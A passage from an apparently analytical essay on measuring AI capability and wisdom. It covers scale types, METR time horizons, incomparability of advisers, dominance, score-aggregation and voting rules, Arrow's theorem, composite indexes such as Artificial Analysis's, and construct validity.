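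These distinctions affect even a simple average. Suppose raters grade answers as poor, fair, good or excellent, and someone codes the grades as 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model with one poor and one excellent answer averages 2.5 and beats a model with two fair answers, which averages 2. Coding the grades as 1, 3, 3.5 and 4 keeps them in the same order, but the second model now wins, 3 to 2.5. If the grades are only ordinal, neither coding is more correct.

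Many benchmark scores count correct answers. A count has a true zero, so eighty correct answers are twice as many as forty. The problem comes when someone treats the count as an amount of the property being measured. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the example of two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first got 50 per cent more answers right, but it would be absurd to call that person 50 per cent better at maths.

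To use numbers for more than ranking, researchers need evidence that relations among the numbers match relations among the things they measure. This is the central idea of the representational theory of measurement. The evidence is easy to get for length, because two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod, just as 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody knows an equivalent way to combine the wisdom of two advisers. The physicist Norman Campbell raised this objection to measuring sensations such as loudness, and argued that a consistent order does not by itself justify adding the numbers or taking their ratios.

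In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey got around the objection with conjoint measurement, which uses the joint effect of two attributes instead of laying things end to end. On a benchmark, for example, the chance of success might depend on the system's ability and the item's difficulty. Researchers would compare many combinations of the two and record only which gave the higher chance. If these comparisons satisfy certain conditions, both ability and difficulty can be measured on interval scales. One condition is that the systems rank in the same order on every item. If system A does better than system B on algebra but worse on geometry, no single amount of ability can explain the results.

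The Australian psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychologists have mostly skipped this kind of test. He argues that measuring a length means discovering how many times it contains a unit. In his view, it is an empirical question whether wisdom or intelligence has the structure to be measured this way. Psychologists assumed that it does, and Stevens made this easier by defining measurement as assigning numerals according to rules, a definition under which any consistent way of marking a questionnaire measures something.

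Michell's point applies to the SD-WISE. Adding up the answers assumes that the step from "neutral" to "agree" equals the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", and that a step on decision-making equals a step on reading people's feelings. No experiment has shown that these steps represent equal amounts of wisdom. A common defence is that scores can be useful without being amounts. If people with high totals gave advice that others were later glad of, that would justify using the SD-WISE to predict good advice, but not claiming that one group is 10 per cent wiser than another.

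### Is twice the time horizon twice the ability?

Another approach is to use an existing unit that has a true zero. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports their ability at software tasks in minutes and hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, because models are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

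Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyse METR's results on 228 tasks. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 per cent of them it had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead. METR then ran each model on the tasks and fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

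log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers that METR estimates for the model. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂(t) = α/β. For example, if α is 4 and β is 0.5, log₂(t) is 8 and the horizon is 256 minutes. On a task twice as long, the model's chance of success falls to about 38 per cent.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. By May 2026 the leading models did so well that METR warned its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Journalists often describe growth in the horizon as growth in ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming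 hard to measure* (2026), for instance, said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

A model with twice the horizon has an even chance on tasks that take people twice as long. Lewis shows that if we also took it to be twice as able, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would count as a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. The horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, and that gain of 426 minutes is more than Opus 4.5's whole horizon.

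We could instead say that ability rises by the same amount each time the horizon doubles. Going from 4 minutes to 256 would then raise ability six times as much as going from 256 to 512. This is more plausible, but it turns exponential growth in hours into steady growth in ability. Both descriptions fit the same data, and knowing that hours have a true zero doesn't help us choose between them.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that each doubling of t doesn't add the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight-line relationship between log₂(t) and difficulty with a flexible curve, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks across that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.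 The statistical model also directly estimates each AI system's ability, but the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius, so "twice the ability" has no meaning.

The human times are another source of uncertainty. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It also acknowledges that top engineers would have finished the tasks faster than the people it timed, which would have shortened every model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence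 of the pace of progress on these tasks than of how good any one model is.

The unit doesn't carry over to other work either. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight. It also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the work people can hand over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### Two wise advisers

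Whatever the unit, the argument for a single number still works only if we can compare every pair. Suppose Willa's children are quarrelling over money, and she can consult either of two people. Nora is a retired judge who has seen hundreds of families fall out over wills, and her blunt warnings usually prove right. Tom is a hospital chaplain who knows little about wills, but his questions help people see what they care about. Many of us would hesitate to call either one wiser.

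Nora and Tom don't seem to be equally wise. Suppose Nora takes a short course and gets slightly better at noticing when a client is hiding a debt, which makes her a little wiser than before. If she had been exactly as wise as Tom, she would now be wiser than he is. But the course hardly seems to settle which of them is wiser.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz used it to compare a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form. A may be neither better nor worse than B. If a slightly improved A is then better than the original A but not better than B, A and B are not equally good. If the argument works for Nora and Tom, the first premise is false for wisdom.

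There are several ways to resist it. Nora or Tom may be wiser without our knowing enough to tell. Or "wiser" may be vague, like "tall", so that there is no settled answer about which of them is wiser. The philosopher John Broome explains apparent cases of incomparability this way. Others argue that the language of comparison guarantees that one of any two things is at least as wise as the other.

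Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows two things can't be compared. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", in addition to better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that one small difference of a single kind can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Critics object that people who believe in incomparability have no reason to grant her that principle.

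A benchmark designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because none of these views would justify publishing a ranking of Nora and Tom. If there is a fact about who is wiser but we don't know it, the ranking is a guess. If "wiser" is vague, the ranking depends on which of several acceptable ways the designer chose to make it precise. If Nora and Tom are on a par, their scores can't show it, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Giving both advisers 80 would imply that the smallest improvement in Nora puts her ahead.

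Wisdom can still sometimes be ranked. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that things can be ordered without a common unit. Nora is wiser than a gambler who tells Willa to put the inheritance on a horse, even if nobody can say by how many units. A narrower question also helps. If Willa asks only who gives better advice on disputed wills, the answer is probably Nora. The first premise is strongest for narrow skills and large differences, and weakest when close rivals are compared on a broad property.

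### Ranking only the clear cases

A designer who gives up the first premise can publish a profile of sub-scores and rank one system above another only when it is at least as good on every sub-score and better on at least one. This is called dominance. The designer doesn't have to choose weights, because any weighted average with positive weights would put the dominant system first.

The drawback is that dominance ranks very few pairs when there are many sub-scores. Suppose two systems have k sub-scores that are independent of one another, and no ties. On each sub-score, either system is equally likely to be ahead. The chance that the first is ahead on all k is (1/2)^k, and the same goes for the second, so the chance that one of them dominates is

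2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1 − k).

One system dominates another if it scores higher on every sub-score. If the sub-scores are independent, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other is 1/2 with two sub-scores, 1/16 with five, and 1/512 with ten. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, of which dominance would rank about twelve on average with five sub-scores and usually none with ten. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a profile of 18 dimensions for language models. If these were independent, dominance would rank an average of one pair in 131,072.

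In reality sub-scores are rarely independent. When they are positively correlated, a system that is ahead on one is more likely to be ahead on the others, so dominance ranks more pairs. If the k sub-scores jointly follow a normal distribution and every two of them correlate at 0.5, the chance that dominance ranks a pair of systems is exactly 2/(k + 1). This is because the k differences between the systems behave like k independent random draws, each minus the same extra draw. They all have the same sign only if the extra draw is the lowest or the highest of the k + 1 draws. For five sub-scores the chance is 1/3, compared with 1/16 if they were independent, and for ten it is 2/11 compared with 1/512. With perfect correlation, dominance ranks every pair, and any one sub-score gives the same order as the whole profile.

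When sub-scores are negatively correlated, one system is less likely to dominate another. For example, if every gain in refusing dangerous requests makes a system less helpful with harmless ones, no system will dominate another on those two sub-scores.

AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so dominance will often rank a new model above a much older one. It is less likely to separate this month's leading models, which buyers most want to compare, because their differences are smaller and more mixed. A single unlucky result can also undo a dominance ranking, and adding a sub-score can't make an unranked pair rankable unless the two systems tied on all the others.

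### Who needs a single number

People who use benchmarks often have to make a decision, but not every decision requires a complete ranking. A hospital choosing one system from twenty can look at a profile of separate scores and discard any system if another does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. It can then choose among the rest according to its own needs, without ranking the systems it rejected.

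A legal threshold requires a yes or a no for every system, which amounts to a score of 1 or 0. A regulator can reach that verdict without averaging the sub-scores, by setting a minimum for each one. Driving tests often work this way, so a perfect score on the theory test does not make up for running a red light on the road test.

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that its responses earn more of a numerical reward. Each adjustment changes the same parameters, so it may improve one quality at the expense of another. Developers can add limits, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, but the training procedure must still combine the qualities and limits into one direction of change. Training also typically aims for the highest average reward over many responses, so the sizes of the differences between rewards matter as well as their order. The ordering argument doesn't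 justify those sizes, and training against any imperfect score is also subject to Goodhart's law.

There is strong pressure to publish a single number, though it isn't required. A number fits in a headline, and it lets readers compare models they have never used. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have reposted METR's chart endlessly, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. A table of results on 228 tasks would hardly have spread as widely. Numbers also carried prestige long before AI. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin called knowledge without numbers "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* records.

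In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter traced part of this appeal to distrust, arguing that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders doubt their judgement. Nineteenth-century British actuaries had enough standing to insist on their own discretion, but the US Army Corps of Engineers developed increasingly formal cost-benefit calculations to defend its decisions about dams and waterways against powerful rivals. A company or regulator choosing among AI systems can be in the same position as the engineers, because picking the system with the highest score is easier to defend to a sceptic than preferring one after reading the profiles.

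In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described how putting different qualities on a common scale changes what people pay attention to. Once Nora has 82 and Tom has 79, the difference between a judge's experience and a chaplain's questions is reduced to 3 points. People can then decide more quickly, and strangers can check the decision more easily. It also becomes harder to object that the two advisers are good at different things, because a single score doesn't show what each is good at.

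The argument that a benchmark must end in one number therefore holds only for people who need to compare every pair of systems they might meet and get transitive results (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). Someone who trains a model needs this, as does anyone who insists on a complete ranking. A hospital that wants one good system doesn't, nor does a researcher with a result to publish. Even a complete ranking requires only an order, so it doesn't justify saying that the first system is twice as wise as the second.

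## Combining several measures into one score

Anyone who needs a complete ranking has to combine the sub-scores somehow, and the rule they choose can decide the winner. Suppose a small wisdom benchmark has two components, knowledge of life and humility, both on a scale from 0 to 1. System A gets 0.90 for knowledge and 0.40 for humility. System B gets 0.62 for each. People can agree on all four numbers and still put either system first:

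| Rule | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.65 | 0.62 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.62 | B |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.62 | B |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so A's is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60. The minimum is the lower sub-score. Choosing one of these rules commits the designer to a view of how far knowledge can make up for a lack of humility in a wise adviser.

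### How far strength makes up for weakness

With a plain average, a gain of 0.01 in knowledge always offsets a loss of 0.01 in humility, however low the humility score already is. Scores of 1.00 for knowledge and 0.25 for humility would average 0.625, still above B's 0.62.

With the geometric mean, a weakness gets harder to offset as it gets worse. Doubling one sub-score makes up for halving the other, and a zero on either gives a zero overall. At A's scores of 0.90 for knowledge and 0.40 for humility, a small gain in humility raises the overall score 2.25 times as much (0.90 ÷ 0.40) as an equal gain in knowledge. The minimum allows no compensation, so A would still score 0.40 even if its knowledge rose to 1.00.

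All three rules belong to one family. For sub-scores x and y, the formula is

((xᵖ + yᵖ) / 2)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the plain average. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to negative infinity. A scores higher than B when p is above about 0.4, and lower when p is below that. Further testing of A and B would not show which value of p is right for wisdom.

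A designer can also keep the average and change the weights. If knowledge has weight w and humility has the rest, A wins only if

0.90w + 0.40(1 − w) > 0.62,

which means that w must exceed 0.44. Equal weights therefore favour A, and a designer who gave humility 60 per cent of the weight would favour B.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on how the designer divides up the property. Suppose she splits humility into admitting uncertainty and accepting correction, and each system scores the same on both parts as it did on humility as a whole. With three equal weights, A averages 0.57 and B still averages 0.62. B now scores higher because knowledge carries only a third of the weight, although neither system has changed.

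Changing the scale of one component can have the same effect. Suppose human experts average 0.70 on the humility test, and the designer divides each humility score by 0.70 so that 1 means expert level. A's score becomes 0.57 and B's becomes 0.89. The plain averages are now 0.74 for A and 0.75 for B, so the order reverses.

Moving a component's zero point can change which system has the higher geometric mean, although multiplying the component by a constant can't, because that changes both systems' results by the same factor. If the knowledge questions are true-or-false, guessing would earn 0.50, and a designer might reasonably rescale the scores so that guessing earns 0 and answering everything correctly still earns 1. A's knowledge score becomes 0.80 and B's becomes 0.24. A then has the higher geometric mean, 0.57 to 0.39, and even the higher minimum, 0.40 to 0.24. Comparing systems by their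 minimums makes sense only if 0.40 for humility is as poor as 0.40 for knowledge.

### Symptoms and ingredients

The right rule for combining components depends partly on how they relate to the property. Psychologists call components reflective when they are effects of one underlying property. For example, ten vocabulary quizzes reflect the size of a person's vocabulary, so their scores should rise and fall together, and replacing one quiz with another should make little difference.

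Formative components are the parts that make up a property, such as strength and stamina in physical fitness, and they need not be correlated. Dropping stamina from a fitness test would change what the test measures.

If knowledge and humility both reflected a single trait, at least one of A's scores would probably be inaccurate. An average suits this case because independent errors partly cancel out. The designer can give the more reliable component more weight, or use statistical methods that estimate a common factor. The minimum is a bad choice because it tends to select the score that error lowered most.

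If the measures cover different ingredients of wisdom, such as knowledge and humility, a system can score high on one and low on another without contradiction. The weights then express how much each ingredient matters to wisdom, and whoever chooses them has to justify them. An average suits ingredients that can replace each other, as money in one bank account can replace money in another. The minimum suits ingredients that are all indispensable, such as a car's brakes and steering. The geometric mean is a compromise for ingredients that are all necessary but can partly make up for one another.

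The low correlations among measures of wisdom are worrying if the measures are all symptoms of one trait, but not if they are ingredients that together make up wisdom, because ingredients don't have to correlate. For the same reason, a designer who calls the components ingredients can't cite high correlations among them as proof that the test works. She needs outside evidence, such as a finding that people with high scores make better decisions.

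### A wisdom score set by the weakest component

In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) takes the formative view and uses the lowest component score as the overall score. The framework tests whether an AI system's advice stays appropriate as a situation changes. In one example, a research team has a file of records on individual participants but may publish only aggregate figures. The system should withhold the file and permit a checked aggregate. If a sponsor then demands the original file, the system should still withhold it. If an audit finds that someone could reconstruct the records from the aggregate, the system should call for a pause.

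Seven of the nine components concern the advice at each stage, including how it handles evidence, conflicting values, the people affected and delayed consequences. Raters mark each from 0 to 4, and the component score is the probability that a qualified rater would give at least 3. The other two components measure how often the system responds adequately to relevant news and how often it keeps to a sound position when someone only applies more pressure.

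Piran's main result is a profile of nine components. It adds a secondary score, which is 100 times the lowest component. One hypothetical system has components ranging from 0.75 to 0.90. Averaging them would give it 84 out of 100, but its score is 75. If its weakest component, awareness of consequences, rises from 0.75 to 0.81, its score rises only to 80, because two other components are at 0.80.

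The two components concerning change show why Piran doesn't want a high score on one component to offset a low score on another. A system that withholds everything at every stage of the data-release case would get 1 for steadiness, because it doesn't give way on the one occasion that counts towards that component. But its advice would be adequate after only one of the three relevant changes. Averaging the two scores would give the system 0.67, while taking the minimum gives it 0.33.

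Measurement error tends to pull the minimum down. Suppose both of B's true scores are 0.62, and each measurement is equally likely to come out 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. The lower reading is 0.57 in three cases out of four and 0.67 in the other, so it averages 0.595. A's lower reading is always its humility score, so the errors in it cancel out over repeated tests. The minimum is therefore biased against balanced systems like B, which it was supposed to favour.

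Piran simulated a system whose lowest two components were 1.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. With 24 scenarios in each subject area, the estimated minimum was 0.55 points too low on average and came from the component that was actually weakest only 64 per cent of the time. With 96 scenarios the bias nearly disappeared, but the minimum still came from the wrong component 15 per cent of the time. The half-point bias is small, and the uncertainty about which component is weakest matters more to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

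Piran acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the instrument. In the paper's only real ratings, evaluators, mostly physicians, used an earlier set of criteria to rate medical advice from six chatbots. Ranking the chatbots by their average score gave a somewhat different order from ranking them by their weakest area, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This confirms that the choice of rule matters in practice, but doesn't show that either order is right. Piran proposes testing whether adding the nine components to measures of general capability improves predictions of how good a system's decisions are.

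### Treating components as voters

A designer who doubts that the sub-scores share a scale can use only the order of the systems on each component. Combining these orders is like running an election in which the components are voters and the systems are candidates. A and B would tie, because each wins on one component, and none of the rescalings above would change that. Splitting humility into two components would break the tie by giving B two votes to one.

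*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applies eight voting rules to AI benchmarks. The rules differ in how they treat strengths and weaknesses. The plurality rule counts first places, so it rewards a system that is best at a few tasks even if it is poor at the rest. The threshold rule favours the system with the fewest last places. The Borda rule gives points for every place, with the same gap between first and second as between ninth and tenth.

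Many researchers were claiming at the time that AI systems had passed humans on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. That claim depended partly on the decision to average scores. The systems had overtaken the human baseline by average score, but plurality voting moved the human baseline on GLUE up 13 places to second, and on SuperGLUE people came first under three of the rules.

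When tasks are treated as voters, they can also be given different weights. Rofin and colleagues found that ten of SuperGLUE's 22 entries could beat or tie with every rival in head-to-head comparisons under some choice of task weights. One of the ten, a model called T5, does so when the weight is split equally between just two tasks. A developer who could choose the weights after seeing the results would have a good chance of finding some that put its own system first.

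### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. For a benchmark with at least three systems and at least two components, the conditions are:

- The rule works for every possible combination of component rankings.
- It produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- If one system is ahead of another on every component, it is ahead overall.
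- No single component decides the order whatever the others show.
- The order of two systems depends only on how the components rank those two, so adding a third system can't change it.

The theorem does not apply to averaging the scores themselves, because averaging uses the sizes of the differences between scores as well as their order. However, these sizes must be comparable across components.

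Common voting rules break different conditions. Many benchmarks rank systems by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a system wins across all tasks, which breaks the last condition. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks and three models, in which the first two models have 10 wins each. After a fourth model is added, the first model beats it on six tasks and the second beats it on all nine, so the second leads by 19 wins to 16, even though the first two models' results against each other haven't changed.

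Taking a majority vote on each pair of systems avoids this problem but can break transitivity. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both failures in real results. They used the scores of 23 language models, all now old, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. These came from the HELM project, which records speed and output length as well as accuracy. On formal logic, three of the models had these results:

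| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and outputs. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If each measure counts as one vote, every model wins one majority vote and loses another, so no ranking can match all three votes.

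Gordienko and colleagues searched many sets of three metrics and, for 51 of the 57 subjects, found at least one set that produced a cycle. In a separate analysis of nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, majority voting gave a transitive ranking 94 per cent of the time, compared with the 67 per cent expected from random rankings.

Whether the formal logic cycle is much of a paradox is also debatable. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are a fraction of a byte shorter, although its accuracy is about 25 percentage points lower. Most buyers would readily choose GPT-4. The cycle arises because majority voting counts a trivial difference in length as much as a large difference in accuracy.

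To show the effect of adding a model, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average place on accuracy, time and length. In high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus lost a place on time and GPT-3.5 did not. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Adding a model reversed the order of at least one existing pair in 44 of the 57 subjects.

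### When the trouble disappears

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce them all. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns in the rankings that guarantee majority voting gives a transitive result, though two of them do so only when the number of metrics is odd.

The rankings of the models on each metric may be single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged along a line so that, on every metric, they rank lower the further they are from the best one in either direction. On questions about human ageing, the line runs from a newer version of GPT-4, through an older one, to GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4 is the most accurate, the older GPT-4 gives the shortest answers, and GPT-3.5 is the fastest. The older GPT-4 still beats each of the other two models on two of the three metrics.

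Majority voting also works if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks all of one group above all of the other. The higher group can differ from metric to metric. The last pattern is near-consensus, in which any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently.

Majority voting usually gives a transitive ranking when the metrics measure almost the same thing. It always did so with three versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the wording of an answer. With one accuracy metric and the two efficiency metrics, it did so 81 per cent of the time. Voting is therefore safest when the components reflect one property, but in that case a plain average would usually give much the same order.

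One method can beat all the others even when the methods can't be fully ranked. In a comparison of seven older machine-learning methods by accuracy and running time, only 40 of 80 datasets produced a transitive ranking, but on another 21, one method still beat all the others. Where no method does, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every method outside it, and letting users choose from that group.

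### The price of diversity

Designers often combine many different tasks in the hope that the total will be more representative. Zhang and Hardt found that this diversity makes the overall ranking more sensitive to changes that leave the order of the models on each task intact. They measured diversity by how much that order differs between tasks, and sensitivity by how far the overall ranking could move after such changes.

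For benchmarks that average scores, the change replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Doing this to a quarter of the answers on the knowledge test would shrink A's expected lead over B on that test from 0.28 to 0.21. B leads by 0.22 on humility, so B would have the higher average even though A would still be ahead on knowledge.

Across seven such benchmarks and a few artificial ones for comparison, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96. OpenLLM, a leaderboard that mixes commonsense, maths and science tasks, was among the most diverse. In the worst case the researchers found, one of its models moved 86 per cent of the length of the ranking. For SuperGLUE, whose tasks largely agree, the figure was 33 per cent. On eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, the researchers added weaker models instead of random answers. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, perhaps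 partly because they had to estimate some missing scores.

These are worst cases, and the search for them could randomise almost all the answers on some tasks. But when Zhang and Hardt left at least half the answers on every task unchanged, an OpenLLM model could still move 45 per cent of the way.

They call such changes irrelevant because the order of models on each task stays the same. But in an average, adding random answers to a task has the same effect as reducing its weight. If the tasks measure different parts of the property, their weights are highly relevant. The result can then be explained more simply: the weights largely decide the ranking when different models do best on different tasks, and hardly matter otherwise.

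### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis publishes one of the best-known composite scores for AI models. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Category | Evaluation | What it involves | Weight |
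|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows | 15% |
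| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual accuracy (10%) and not guessing wrongly (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

The weights determine how much a gain on one measure counts relative to a gain on another. Ten more points on FrontierCode raise the index by 1.5, as much as 30 more points on GDP.pdf. For AA-Omniscience, cutting wrong guesses by two percentage points raises the index as much as increasing accuracy by one. A model that declined every question would still get the full 5 points for avoiding wrong guesses.

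AA-Briefcase also needs rescaling because its result is an Elo rating, which rises as a system wins head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For a model within those limits, a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have made the same gain worth 1.5, which has the same effect as doubling the evaluation's weight.

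Some of the individual evaluations score each task mostly by its weakest part, so a single serious fault can reduce the task's score to zero. A model gets credit for a GDP.pdf task only if it meets every criterion, and there are about 13 per task. If it met each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about half the tasks. On FrontierCode, failing any essential check gives a zero. In the combined score, however, a model can make up for failing at coding altogether by doing well at science.

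A combined score doesn't show where a model is strong. Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists the open-weight model Mistral Large 4 at 26.0, with about 41 for knowledge work, 19 for coding, 13 for science and 32 for general questions. A model with 26 in every category would get the same combined score. Using the lowest category score instead would distinguish the two models, but the categories may differ in difficulty, so the lowest score may come from the hardest test rather than the model's weakest ability.

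Artificial Analysis has also used nine versions of its index this year, so Raschka records the version with each score. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a shift towards tasks that models carry out as agents, and gave that category 34 per cent of the total and general questions 18 per cent. By October the four categories were equal again. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the models that grade the answers in August, most totals moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points.

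These weights would matter little if the four categories were effects of one general ability, but if they are components of intelligence, giving each a quarter is a substantial claim about what intelligence consists of. The company has a better basis for choosing weights for narrower purposes. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* sets weights for particular professions according to how often each ability appears in their real work. The finance and accounting index gives AA-Briefcase a weight of 30 per cent, twice its weight in the main index.

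## Construct validity, with understanding as the example

Well-chosen weights are of little use unless an index's evaluations measure the right abilities, and someone has to show that they do. Psychologists faced the same problem much earlier with tests of people, and they developed the idea of construct validity while trying to solve it.

### Testing a property that nobody can observe

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then explained the newest part of its advice in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

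The other kinds of validity cover easier cases. Sometimes the tester can observe the outcome they care about, which is called the criterion. A flying school could test its applicants, record how well each of them flew a year later, and correlate the two. Cronbach and Meehl call this predictive validity, or concurrent validity if the school collects both results at about the same time. For content validity, the tester has to check that the questions fairly sample an agreed body of material, such as the rules of the road.

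Construct validity is for properties such as anxiety or wisdom, which have neither an agreed criterion nor an agreed syllabus. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that researchers write down how the property should relate to other properties and to things they can observe, then test those predictions. A measure of anxiety, for instance, should go up before an operation and down after a sedative. They called such a web of predictions a nomological network, from a Greek word that Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, translates as "lawful". If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is flawed, and researchers have to find out which. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists have followed this advice, so nobody knows the construct validity of many popular measures.

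### Four kinds of evidence

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, sorts the faults of a test into two groups. A test may leave out part of the property, or its scores may depend on something outside the property. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge of history deserves. A reading test can give pupils who already know the passage higher scores than their reading deserves. Whether a skill is irrelevant depends on the property being measured. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but American maths teachers included it in what they called "mathematical power".

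Content evidence helps show whether a test has left something out. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from the AIME, an American maths competition that pupils sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it will do with larger numbers.

Convergent evidence comes from comparing a test with other tests of the same property. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes a statistical model for this purpose and uses mathematical reasoning as its example. If MATH, FrontierMath and MathBench all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. But models might also do well on all three because they are good at following instructions.

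Discriminant evidence addresses that worry by checking that a test does not agree too closely with tests of different properties. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports such a failure in surveys where researchers use language models in place of human respondents, asking each model to answer as a particular person would. One questionnaire about work has separate parts for how well people do their own tasks and how much they contribute beyond them. Models tended to treat a hard-working character as good at everything and gave similar answers to both parts. Across several questionnaires and 37 models, an average of 67 per cent of the pairs of parts overlapped too much to count as separate measures, compared with only 4 of 12 pairs among human respondents.

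Predictive evidence comes from behaviour outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with the same models' behaviour on real-world tasks. If a model rejected every sexist statement on a questionnaire but wrote weaker job references for women than for equally qualified men, its good score would mislead anyone who wanted to use the model to write references.

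### Where Messick and Borsboom disagree

Messick applies validity to the conclusions people draw from a test score and the ways they use it, rather than to the test itself. The same score can therefore support one conclusion well and another badly. Judging validity also includes checking the consequences of using the test, such as whether a new exam improves teaching as its supporters promised.

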